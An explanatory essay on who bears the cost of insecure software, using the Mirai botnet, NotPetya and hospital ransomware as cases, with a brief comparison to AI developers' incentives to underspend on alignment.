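# Who Bears the Cost of Insecure Software and of Catastrophic AI Risk

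## What is an externality, and why is insecure software called one?

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people not party to it and that the activity's price does not reflect. Factory smoke is the standard example. The factory and its customers agree on a price for the goods, and the neighbors, who had no say in the deal, pay for the extra laundry. Since about 2000, a group of economists and computer scientists has argued that insecure software also creates an externality, because when criminals break into it, much of the damage falls on people who neither made nor bought it. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) make a similar argument about the companies that build it.

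A home security camera shows who is involved. Suppose that its software maker shipped every unit with the same easily guessed password. The buyer plugs the camera in, points it at the front door and forgets about it. An attacker finds it over the internet, logs in, and does the same with fifty thousand others. The attacker now has a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one person's remote control, and uses it to flood the website of a shop in another country with traffic until the site stops responding. The shop's owner is a third party: someone who neither made nor bought the product but suffers from it anyway. (The Mirai botnet did this with real cameras in 2016.)

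The camera's maker and its buyer are the two parties who could have prevented the attack, but it has cost them almost nothing. The maker has already sold the camera, and the buyer can still use it to see the front door.

### Private cost, external cost and the social optimum

Economists divide a loss like this one into a private cost, which falls on whoever decides how much to spend on preventing it, and an external cost, which falls on everyone else.

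Suppose the password flaw will cause $10 million of expected losses, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Of this, $1 million falls on the maker and $9 million on shop owners and other strangers. A fix would cost $2 million and halve the expected losses. That would save everyone together $5 million, but the maker would save only $500,000, which is less than the cost of the fix, so the maker doesn't pay for it.

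The social optimum is the level of spending at which one more dollar of prevention saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, counting everyone's losses. Some hacking remains at that level, because stopping the last of it would cost more than it saved. A maker who counts only the private cost spends less than the social optimum. Internalizing an external cost means bearing it, or at least taking it into account. A maker who internalized the other $9 million would buy the fix.

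To count deaths alongside financial losses, analysts usually give them a dollar value called the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people or governments will pay for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to avoid one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. However, Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency was dropping its longstanding practice of putting a dollar value on health when it sets pollution limits.

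The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Information Security and Externalities*, also counts harm to the buyer as an externality. He argues that software vendors weigh the cost of better security against what insecurity costs them (patches, occasional bad press, some lost sales) and ignore what their customers spend on protecting themselves. But a buyer, unlike a stranger, could in principle refuse to pay full price for a camera that is likely to let burglars watch the house.

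But buyers can't tell which cameras those are. Anderson and Moore explain this in *The Economics of Information Security* with George Akerlof's model of used cars. A town has fifty good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and fifty bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer $1,500, but nobody sells a good car at that price, so the price falls toward $1,000 and only bad cars are sold. Software buyers are in the same position, and often even the vendor doesn't know how secure the product is. An accurate security label would help with this, but it would do little for the shop owner, because a buyer who knew exactly how insecure the camera was would still have no selfish reason to pay more to protect a stranger.

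### Taxing the harm, or bargaining over it

The English economist Arthur Pigou worked out the classic theory in the early twentieth century. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he described a person who, while providing a paid service to a second person, harms others who cannot enforce compensation. Factory smoke, for example, damaged buildings and vegetables and left whole towns paying for extra washing and artificial light. Changing the contract between seller and customer would not help the injured people, because they were not party to it. Pigou proposed that the state tax activities that harm outsiders and subsidize those that benefit them. If the tax equals the damage, a factory owner deciding whether to buy cleaner chimneys has to weigh their price against the harm the smoke does to others. A tax on cameras would have to vary with how insecure each model was, because a flat charge would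 reduce sales without giving any maker a reason to fix a password.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that economists turned to this remedy too quickly. Stopping the smoke harms the factory, so there is potential harm on both sides, and the two might settle the matter themselves. Coase's example is a cattle-raiser whose third steer would trample $3 worth of a neighbor's crops each year. If the law makes the raiser pay for damage, the raiser adds the steer only if it earns more than $3 above its other costs. If the law doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the steer away, and a raiser who keeps it gives up that money. The law determines who pays whom, but the third steer costs the raiser $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size.

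This works if bargaining is free, which Coase called a very unrealistic assumption. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. The shop owner can't find the people to bargain with before the attack, because nobody knows which cameras will be used or whose website they will hit. Afterwards there are fifty thousand camera owners in dozens of countries, each responsible for a share of the damage too small to be worth pursuing. Coase granted that government regulation might well do better when large numbers of people are involved, as with smoke, but he thought that economists overestimated its advantages and that doing nothing was often cheapest.

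Dourado, in *Is there a cybersecurity market failure?*, applies that caution to computer security and argues that an externality does not always lead to a market failure. Norms and other informal institutions may handle some of the problem. The externality may also be what economists call inframarginal. For example, a bank might guard its servers so heavily, for its own reasons, that another dollar of security would make no difference to anyone outside. Outsiders benefit from the bank's spending without paying for it, yet the bank is not spending too little. To show that someone underspends, one therefore has to show that the next dollar would help outsiders, as well as that a failure would hurt them.

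### How the idea reached computer security

In 2000, Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram, then both at Harvard, compared insecure software to pollution and proposed a market based on the comparison. Their scheme, set out in *Pricing Security* (2004), would have created tradable "vulnerability credits". Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, compare these to carbon credits, since someone who connects an insecure PC to the internet, like someone who burns a coal fire, doesn't face the full cost of doing so. In a carbon market, a government issues a limited number of permits, and firms that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to firms that can't. Camp and Wolfram conceded that a price means nothing without payment, but they left largely open how anyone would collect the money for software flaws.

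A different kind of market in vulnerabilities did appear. Camp, in *The State of Economics of Information Security*, cites the technology company 3Com, which bought a previously unknown flaw from an anonymous hacker in October 2005. Most buyers are security companies that want to protect their own subscribers. They pay to learn about flaws, but nobody charges the software maker for shipping them, so the maker still doesn't bear the external cost.

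In *Managing Online Security Risks*, a *New York Times* column from June 2000, the economist Hal Varian argued that liability should rest with whoever can best manage the risk. A few months earlier, vandals had taken over computers on poorly protected university networks and used them to shut down Yahoo and other large sites. Varian observed that this was a nuisance for the universities, while the sites under attack bore most of the cost. He also compared how American and British banks handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain the burden of proof fell on the customer and was almost impossible to meet. British banks grew careless and suffered a wave of fraud. For a hijacked home computer, Varian concluded that the network operator should be liable, since the ordinary owner had no idea how to prevent a takeover.

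Ross Anderson, the Cambridge computer scientist who did the cash machine research, turned the point into a general argument the following year. *Why Information Security is Hard* argued that insecurity owes at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical weakness. Anderson credited Varian with the insight that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves but would hardly spend $1 to stop their machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. The amounts are illustrations and do not appear in Varian's column. Anderson likened the situation to a village common, where each peasant who adds a sheep gets nearly all of the benefit and a hundredth of the damage to the grass. The paper also explained that in a market where the first popular product tends to win, it is perfectly rational for vendors to ship early and fix the flaws by version 3.

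Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalled that about 17 people came to hear the paper at a conference in December 2001. The first workshop on the subject met at Berkeley six months later. By October 2006 the field was large enough for *Science* to publish a review by Anderson and Moore, which compared network insecurity to air pollution and traffic congestion. The congestion comparison is useful because drivers who cause a jam also sit in it. Each driver feels some of the harm but ignores the much larger part that falls on everyone else.

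### Where the comparison with pollution holds and where it strains

An insecure camera harms nobody until a criminal exploits it, whereas a factory's smoke does harm directly. Does it still make sense to call the camera's maker a polluter?

Pigou would probably have counted the harm from insecure software as an externality, even though it passes through an attacker's wrongdoing. One example in *The Economics of Welfare* is the drinks trade, which Pigou, following Bernard Shaw, wanted to charge for the extra police and prisons that drinking makes necessary. That harm also passes through other people's wrongdoing. It fits the definition because the seller's decision raises a cost that strangers pay, and so does a decision to ship software with a guessable password.

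The criminal complicates the question of who should pay, though. Schneier lists the company that sold the flawed software, the person who wrote the attack tool, the attacker, and the owner of the network, and argues that none of them should carry all of the liability. Another option is to go after the criminals, which Anderson came to favor after working on a study of what online crime costs. In 2010 a botnet called Rustock sent about a third of the world's spam and earned its operators about $3.5 million, while the world spent about $1 billion fighting spam. Anderson calculated that Rustock cost others roughly a hundred dollars for every dollar its operators earned. This assigns Rustock a third of the spending, though most of the filters would have been necessary without it. A few gangs were behind many such schemes, so arresting them looked like a good use of money, yet the police got £20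 million of the extra £650 million that Britain set aside for cybersecurity from 2011 to 2015.

Arrests are harder when the gang lives abroad, and software makers can act before any crime takes place. Their customers can take precautions too. Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, modeled a market in which both the vendor and its customers can invest in security. In the model, making the vendor liable for all damage was inefficient because the vendor spent too little on deterring attacks and too much on limiting the damage afterwards. A minimum security standard combined with partial liability did better.

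The harm from insecure software is also hard to measure, which is perhaps the most serious difficulty for anyone who wants to copy Pigou's tax. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions, but the harm from a software flaw depends on whether criminals find it, what they do with it, and how well their victims have prepared. Criminals might use it to build a botnet, or to spread ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that its operators can demand payment. The pollution comparison is therefore sound about who ends up paying, but much less helpful for deciding how much to charge the maker.

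### The parallel claim about AI

Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including when no one is checking. Alignment spending is the money, staff and computing power that go into it. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm as severe as mass death, human extinction, or losses larger than any company could pay.

The claim is that an AI developer is in the same position as the camera maker. The developer decides how much to spend on alignment, but if its system caused a catastrophe, other people would bear nearly all of the loss, and most of them would have neither built nor bought the system. A developer that weighs only its own costs will therefore spend less than is best for society, and with stakes this large the shortfall could be enormous. In one respect AI may fit the pollution comparison better than software does, because a badly aligned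 system could do the damage itself, without a criminal exploiting it.

The comparison fits less well in other respects. An AI developer's staff and owners would die in an extinction along with everyone else, whereas nobody at the camera company loses a website when the shop does. Customers will also pay for an AI system that does what they intend, so developers have commercial reasons to spend on alignment regardless of any harm to strangers. If those reasons alone raised spending to the social optimum, AI developers would be like the heavily guarded bank, with a real externality but no underspending to correct.

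## Who paid for the Mirai botnet?

Mirai was a program that took over home cameras, video recorders and routers in 2016 and used them to force websites offline. It is a real case to compare with the imaginary camera, because researchers counted the infected devices and others tried to estimate what the attacks cost.

Mirai grew out of a protection racket in computer gaming. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* recounts that Paras Jha and Josiah White ran a company that sold protection from online attacks to people who hosted servers for the game Minecraft. According to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025), such a server could earn upwards of $100,000 over the summer months. Jha and White launched attacks themselves and then offered to make them stop. They built Mirai for this purpose with a third man, Dalton Norman, and also rented it out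 to strangers. It launched distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, the same kind of flood that hit the imaginary shop.

### How Mirai spread

Each infected device tried random internet addresses to find other devices that accepted logins through Telnet, an old system for controlling a machine remotely. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, most of them factory settings such as "admin" and "1234". If a pair worked, it sent the device's address and password to the operators' server, and another of their machines logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then began searching too, and attacked when the operators sent a command.

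Restarting a device removed Mirai, but another infected machine could soon reinfect it if the password stayed the same. Krebs on Security (2018) estimated that a cheap camera with its factory settings would be infected after about three minutes on the internet. Owners had little reason to notice, since the camera kept working.

The best measurements are in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), in which Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked the botnet's growth over seven months. They monitored a block of 4.7 million internet addresses for Mirai's searches. They could recognize these because Mirai set a normally random number in each message equal to the address it was contacting, which would happen by chance only about once in four billion messages. They then counted how many devices were searching at the start of each hour. Counting addresses instead would have greatly overstated the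 botnet's size, because internet providers often give a device a new address. The searches came from 55.4 million addresses, but the botnet never had more than about 600,000 devices at once.

Mirai appeared on August 1, 2016 and infected about 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within twenty hours. It held at 200,000 to 300,000 devices that September, peaked at 600,000 in late November, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Researchers could identify fewer than a third of the infected devices, and most of those they identified were cameras, video recorders and home routers. Large manufacturers such as Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and Cisco were among those with the most infected devices.

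Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had about 41% of the infections when the botnet first reached full size, while half of the targets were in the United States. Bargaining of the kind Coase described was impossible.

### The attack on Brian Krebs

In September 2016, someone rented part of Mirai and used it to take down Krebs on Security, journalist Brian Krebs's site about online crime. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, had been defending the site for free, but it withdrew when the attack began to hurt its paying customers. Google's Project Shield took over and brought the site back. The figures below come from Krebs on Security's 2018 account.

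| Who | Part in the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | Rented part of the botnet | A few hundred dollars |
| Owners of 24,000 devices | Their devices sent up to 620 gigabits of traffic per second | About $13.50 each, or $324,000 in all, and probably less |
| Akamai | Protected the site for free | Millions of dollars, had it continued |
| Brian Krebs | Target | Nearly four days offline |
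| Akamai's paying customers and other internet users | Shared connections with the target | Slower service, which nobody has priced |
| Device makers | Sold devices that Mirai could easily enter | None known |

Adding these costs together would be a mistake, because Akamai's millions are what it would have cost to go on defending Krebs, and the company avoided most of that by withdrawing. Krebs lost the ability to publish for nearly four days, which is hard to price. Still, the attacker paid a few hundred dollars for an attack that Akamai judged too expensive to keep resisting. Bursztein, in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, regards the episode as a sign that such attacks had become a cheap way to censor people.

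The number of devices is doubtful too. Engadget's *Report confirms IoT botnet took down Krebs' security site* (2016) gives 145,000, but Bursztein gives the same number for an attack on the French hosting company OVH a few days earlier. If only 24,000 devices produced the whole 620 gigabits per second, each would have sent about 26 megabits per second, a lot for a home connection in Brazil or Vietnam in 2016. With 145,000 devices, each would have sent about 4. Google also logged nearly 159,000 addresses in one minute of a later flood against the site, and Antonakakis and colleagues matched 96% of them to Mirai. The higher numbers therefore seem at least as plausible. If they are right, the owners' total loss was larger than the table shows, but the loss per owner was not.

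### What the attack cost the owners

The $13.50 figure comes from rIoT, a study by Kim Fong, Kurt Hepler, Rohit Raghavan and Peter Rowland at the University of California, Berkeley. They bought several consumer devices to infect with Mirai in a laboratory and compared electricity and bandwidth use before and after infection. According to The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins*, only two of the devices, a Samsung camera and a Dreambox video recorder, could still run Mirai, and the researchers had to hack the camera first to turn on Telnet.

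When infected, the recorder used less than 1% more electricity, and the camera about 13% more. In half an hour, the recorder sent or received 3 megabytes of extra data, and the camera about 6 when connected by cable. The devices must have been mostly searching for others to infect. At its peak, the Krebs attack would have required each of 24,000 devices to send 26 megabits per second, which amounts to 6 megabytes in about two seconds.

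The team then priced the electricity and bandwidth, allowing for differences in local prices, and applied the result to the Krebs attack. Osborne, in *Mirai DDoS attack against KrebsOnSecurity cost device owners $300,000*, reports costs of $0.42 an hour for electricity and $4,207.03 an hour for bandwidth. These must be totals for all 24,000 devices, since over the attack's 77 hours they add up to almost exactly the study's $324,000. Electricity for the entire attack therefore cost about $32, and nearly all of the $13.50 per device was for bandwidth.

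Krebs suspected that the $13.50 estimate was too high, because most people with fast connections pay a flat monthly fee and would see no extra charge. The Berkeley researchers agreed that the cost might never appear on a bill, and told Krebs on Security that their numbers were "definitely an estimate". But they argued that the internet provider still has to carry the traffic and will probably recover the expense through higher fees.

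This is a fair point, but a provider that raises its fees raises them for every subscriber, including those who never bought a camera. Part of what the study counts as the owners' private cost is therefore external. Even if owners did pay the full $13.50, it would give buyers little reason to pay more for a safer camera.

### Dyn, Liberia and Germany

Mirai's author posted its source code on a hacking forum at the end of September 2016, and other people began running their own versions. On October 21 one of them attacked Dyn, an American company that helped run the domain name system, which turns a website's name into the numerical address a browser needs. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter all depended on Dyn. When Dyn's servers stopped responding, many people couldn't reach those sites, even though the sites' own servers were running normally.

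Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 23 attack commands against Dyn over about six hours. They matched 71% of the attacking addresses to Mirai, so other machines may have taken part. Several of the commands named servers belonging to Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet was attacking Xbox Live and other game hosts around that time. The researchers concluded that the attacker was probably targeting gaming companies and hit Dyn's other customers by accident.

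The harm therefore spread from Dyn to its customers, and then to their customers. Dyn hadn't made or bought the cameras, its customers had only hired Dyn, and the people trying to pay with PayPal that afternoon had probably never heard of Dyn. The total cost in dollars is unknown. Dyn itself has been unable to assess the full damage, according to Famera and colleagues. Lost sales would be a poor measure, since a shopper who couldn't reach Amazon in the afternoon may have bought the same thing that evening.

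Two security companies have published survey figures for the cost of a typical attack. Krebs on Security cites a NETSCOUT Arbor report in which 56% of organizations put the financial impact at between $10,000 and $100,000. Osborne cites a Kaspersky estimate of $120,000 on average for a small or medium-sized business. Both companies sell protection, so they gain if attacks look expensive. It would also be unwise to multiply these figures by the 15,194 attacks that Mirai's operators launched in the five months to February 2017, because the targets included a Russian cooking blog, an Italian politician's website and the servers of rival Mirai operators.

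An attack could be worth a lot to the person who ordered it. Lonestar Cell, a large Liberian telephone company, was attacked 616 times, more than any other target. Daniel Kaye, the British hacker behind the attacks, confessed that a Liberian competitor had paid $10,000 to have Lonestar taken down.

Kaye also caused the one large Mirai incident in which the owners of the infected devices were the main victims. In November 2016, Kaye's version of Mirai tried to hijack routers belonging to customers of Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company, but crashed them instead. About 900,000 customers lost their connections. Deutsche Telekom soon issued a fix, and infections fell.

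Externality theory would predict a quick fix here, since the harm fell on Deutsche Telekom's own customers. But the company could also update its routers automatically, which many camera makers couldn't do with their devices, so incentives don't fully explain the quick fix. Some other providers seem to have acted without a crash to prompt them. Infections at Telefónica Colombia fell by 98.5% between September and February, which Antonakakis and colleagues took as a sign that the company had cleaned up its network.

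### What the makers and the culprits paid

The makers of the devices seem to have paid very little, though some did improve their products. Netgear began paying outsiders in January 2017 to report flaws in its routers. The Berkeley team had trouble finding devices that would still run Mirai, which suggests that several companies had closed off Telnet. But closing off Telnet costs much less than fixing a camera's software for as long as people use it, and makers have a worse record of doing that.

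Part of the reason is that the company whose name is on a device often didn't write its software. Censys gives the example of Boa, a small web server that its developers abandoned in 2005. Chip suppliers include Boa in the software kits that come with their chips, and camera and router makers build on these kits, sometimes without knowing that they contain Boa. In July 2026 more than 500,000 machines on the internet were still running it. The owner can't remove it, because only the maker can issue new software for the device, and once the maker stops, the only remedy is to buy another device. The chip supplier has even less at stake than the camera maker, because it doesn't deal with the owner.

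Governments concentrated on the hackers at the time and only later passed laws on device security. Jha, White and Norman pleaded guilty and agreed to help the FBI fight other botnets in return for lighter sentences. Kaye received a suspended sentence of a year and a half in Germany, then faced charges in Britain of trying to blackmail two banks.

### Botnets since Mirai

The arrests did not end the problem, partly because anyone could copy the published code. Aisuru, a botnet descended from Mirai, appeared in 2024. It relies more on flaws in the devices' software than on factory passwords, and its operators keep looking for new flaws. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* lists cameras, video recorders, routers from Totolink and Linksys, and firewalls from Zyxel among the hijacked devices. Zyxel was also one of the makers with the most devices in Mirai. A related botnet called Kimwolf, which emerged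 in late 2025, took over Android devices whose makers had left an engineers' debugging tool switched on.

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from such attacks, estimated in 2025 that Aisuru had 1 million to 4 million devices. *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* (Paganini, 2026) describes an attack by Aisuru and Kimwolf that reached 31.4 terabits per second, a record at the time and about fifty times the peak of the Krebs attack.

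The attack did far less damage. It lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare's systems blocked it automatically. A website with good protection can now survive a flood that would have overwhelmed almost anyone in 2016, so much of the external cost is now the price of protection rather than outages. Websites pay for that protection much as Pigou's townspeople paid for extra washing. Unprotected websites are still easy to knock offline. Cloudflare found that 98% of attacks in the third quarter of 2026 stayed below 1 gigabit per second, but even that rate is more than enough to overwhelm an ordinary site.

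Internet providers also bear some of the cost, because the traffic crosses their networks on the way to its target. *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026) describes a report by Arelion, which carries traffic between other providers. Aisuru accounted for about a third of the attack traffic on Arelion's network, and the largest attack reached 6.1 terabits per second. Many of the biggest attacks were on gaming and cloud companies, whose customers suffer too. The report gives traffic volumes but not what Arelion or its customers spent dealing with them.

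In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized the control servers of Aisuru, Kimwolf and other botnets. Censys found that only 9% of Aisuru's known control servers stayed active, but within four months the number of known servers had more than doubled from its level before the seizure. This count is rough because it relies on volunteers' reports. Kimwolf broke up into more than twenty competing botnets. According to the network equipment company Nokia, which helped with the operation, the number of devices taking part in attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million.

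Cloudflare is more positive, connecting the operation with a fall in attacks above 1 terabit per second from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third. The timing doesn't fit very well. Cloudflare counted 935 such attacks in the first half of the year, which leaves only 130 for the first quarter, so they became six times as common just after the seizures and fell only later. Mirai's code is also still in use. Mirai-type traffic made up nearly half of the attack data that Cloudflare blocked at the network level in the third quarter, and Poireault (2026), in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*, reported another botnet built on the code in August.

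Operators of the newer botnets also make money by renting out their victims' internet connections, so that a criminal's traffic appears to come from an ordinary home. In at least one case, the manufacturer seems to have taken part. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reported Google's finding that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of television boxes, had shipped more than 1.3 million of them with malware already installed and sold criminals access to them. A manufacturer that earns money from infected boxes has a reason to spend nothing on security, even if its customers would pay for it. Google cut its ties with Videostrong and took legal action to shut down the servers that controlled the boxes.

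## How much of the harm from ransomware and self-spreading malware falls on outsiders?

Unlike the Mirai botnet, which left infected cameras working for their owners, ransomware can shut down the organization it infects. In October 2021, attackers broke into the network of Johnson Memorial, a health system in Franklin, Indiana, and left a note on every server demanding $3 million in Bitcoin (GBH, 2023). A hospital attacked this way is harmed by its own weak security, so outsiders don't bear all the harm from ransomware.

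The rest of the harm falls on outsiders in three ways. Malware may spread from the infected organization to others. While the organization is closed, its customers and suppliers may lose business, and patients may go without care. If the organization pays a ransom, the money may fund further attacks.

The ratio of external to private cost is the outsiders' losses divided by the infected organization's own. If the ratio is 4, an organization that considers only its own losses ignores four-fifths of the damage. The company that wrote the flawed software ignores even more, since it doesn't bear the infected organization's loss either.

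### Spread to other machines

Two outbreaks in 2017, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June, spread from computer to computer without human help. Both used EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency developed and a hacking group leaked that April.

*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) reports that WannaCry infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), which diverted ambulances and canceled operations. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* puts the damage at almost 20,000 canceled appointments and £92 million in lost revenue. Patients' losses would match that sum only if they averaged about £4,600 per cancellation. Some delays in cancer care may have done that much harm, but most cancellations probably didn't. Dameff and colleagues also cite an analysis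 that found no rise in deaths that week, although the attack lasted less than a day. The ratio of patients' losses to the NHS's was therefore probably below one.

NotPetya was more destructive. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how Russian military intelligence planted it in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to report their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but its creators kept no record of the codes that would have unlocked the victims' files. They wanted to paralyze Ukrainian banks, firms and government offices.

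Microsoft had already released a patch against EternalBlue, but many firms hadn't installed it, reportedly because they feared that updates would interfere with their other software. Firms that had installed it could still be harmed by someone else's failure to do so, since NotPetya could infect one unpatched computer, collect passwords from its memory and use them to log in to patched ones.

However, much of this harm stayed within individual companies. NotPetya entered the multinationals through their subsidiaries in Ukraine and then spread across their global networks. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs at its own expense.

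Calculating a ratio for the spread between organizations requires knowing which of them would have escaped if a particular one had been better protected. A worm (a program that spreads by itself) usually has several paths to the same machine, so closing one path might have saved nobody else, much as another dollar of security at Dourado's heavily guarded bank would help no outsider.

### What NotPetya cost the victims' customers

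Losses are easier to measure for companies that never caught NotPetya but depended on a company that did. Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and more than 4,500 news articles for large listed companies that NotPetya had hit directly, and kept the eight for which they had supply-chain data. These included Maersk, FedEx, the drug company Merck and the food company Mondelez. Together the eight reported $1.8 billion in costs, including $670 million at Merck.

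The researchers then used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They compared each firm's profits before and after the attack with those of similar firms that had no such connection. In their example, two American firms of similar size make medical equipment. One ships with Maersk, and the other with a company that has no subsidiary in Ukraine. The first firm's choice of shipper has nothing to do with its own computer security, so if its profits fall further than the second firm's after June 2017, NotPetya is the likely reason.

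The customers' yearly operating profits fell by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their assets, about a quarter of what a typical firm earned. Crosignani and colleagues conservatively estimate the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, about four times what the firms hit directly lost. They found no significant losses among the customers' own customers or among suppliers, perhaps because suppliers could keep delivering or sell to someone else.

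The ratio is less certain than it looks. The $7.3 billion comes from combining the 1.3-point estimate with the customers' average assets and profit rates. With the published averages, the calculation gives $7.3 billion if the customers lost 1.3% of their profits. But in the comparison, profits as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points. The customers had about $9 trillion in assets, so their loss would be nearly $120 billion, which seems far too much for a few weeks of disruption. The comparison counts every firm equally, so one possible explanation is that small customers had heavy losses while the largest, which own most of the assets, lost very little.

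Some of the customers' losses were other firms' gains. If a manufacturer that shipped with Maersk lost orders to a rival that didn't, the gap between the two would grow by more than the total loss to the world. But the study misses some losses, because it leaves out firms in Ukraine, where NotPetya did the most damage, as well as private companies, hospitals and government agencies. The study is good evidence that customers suffered and that their losses could well have exceeded the direct victims', but the figure of four is only a rough guide.

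To the maker of M.E.Doc, all $9.1 billion was somebody else's loss.

### Patients in the attacked hospital and next door

When ransomware shuts down a hospital's computers, patients may lose much more than the hospital loses in revenue. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health counted 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021, with the annual number rising from 43 to 91. The attacks exposed the records of nearly 42 million people and disrupted care in 44% of cases.

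In May 2021, ransomware disrupted four hospitals in San Diego County for four weeks. Together, the hospitals handled about a quarter of the area's inpatients. Dameff and colleagues studied the effect on two nearby emergency departments that belonged to a different organization and whose computers were working normally, comparing three four-week periods.

| At the two neighboring emergency departments | Before | During | After |
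|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time from arrival to brain scan in suspected strokes (minutes) | 19 | 18 | 20 |

Visits went up by 15% during the attack, but nearly two-thirds of the increase remained after the attacked hospitals had recovered, so the attack may not have caused all of it. The increase in ambulance arrivals is stronger evidence of the attack's effect because most of it disappeared afterwards. Stroke patients got their scans as fast as before, even though there were twice as many of them. The neighboring hospitals therefore seem to have put the most urgent cases first and let others wait, and some of those patients gave up and went home.

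These figures aren't enough to calculate the share of the harm that fell on outsiders. The study doesn't put a monetary value on the waiting, follow the people who left, or report what the attacked hospitals lost. The neighboring hospitals' financial accounts wouldn't be enough either, because a hospital gets paid for the extra patients it treats.

The best evidence on deaths is in *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, which links 74 attacks on 163 American hospitals to the records of Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older people. During an attack, ambulances take some of the sickest patients elsewhere, which would distort a simple comparison of death rates before and during the attack. The researchers therefore studied patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. They compared these patients with those who had gone home in the previous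 five weeks, then compared that difference with the same difference at hospitals in the same state that were not under attack.

In their working paper, the chance of dying in the hospital rose by 0.77 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the comparison group, though the lower estimate fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The increase was larger in the 31 attacks that led to diverted ambulances or delayed care, and larger for Black patients. The version published in 2026 reports a rise of 34 to 38%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Hospitals treated 17 to 24% fewer patients in the first week, and patient numbers recovered within three weeks.

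McGlave and colleagues estimated that an average hospital lost about $1.5 million in revenue. The US Department of Transportation values each expected death avoided at $14.2 million, so that loss is equivalent to about a tenth of a death. A hospital would need only 9 to 14 Medicare patients in its beds for the expected extra deaths to outweigh its lost revenue. With 50 such patients, the expected extra deaths would be valued at about 4 to 6 times the lost revenue.

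This estimate may be too high. The researchers found no rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving the hospital, so some of the patients who died may have had only weeks to live. The $1.5 million also excludes investigations, lawyers and any ransom. A 2020 attack cost a chain with more than 200 facilities $67 million, according to Dameff and colleagues. And hospital managers presumably care whether their patients die, so they may take some of this harm into account even if they don't pay for it. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out every patient whom Medicare's standard program doesn't cover.

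McGlave and colleagues also found that neighboring hospitals took in nearly all of the emergency patients whom the attacked hospitals couldn't treat. The neighbors' own patients were no more likely to die, which fits with the stroke care in San Diego. Because the diverted patients were treated nearby, much of an attacked hospital's lost revenue went to its neighbors, so the hospital lost more money than society did.

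### Jaguar Land Rover

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped production at its British factories for five weeks after a cyberattack at the start of September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the cost of such incidents, estimated the loss to the UK at £1.9 billion. ITPro gives the likely range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, not counting any ransom. About 5,000 businesses lost money, and JLR bore more than half of the total loss, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*.

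The ratio of external to private loss was therefore a little under one, much lower than the estimate for NotPetya. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the Centre modeled everyone's losses, whereas Crosignani and colleagues compared companies' reported costs with a statistical estimate of their customers' losses. The Centre also counted only losses in the UK, so counting any harm to JLR's suppliers and dealers abroad would raise the ratio.

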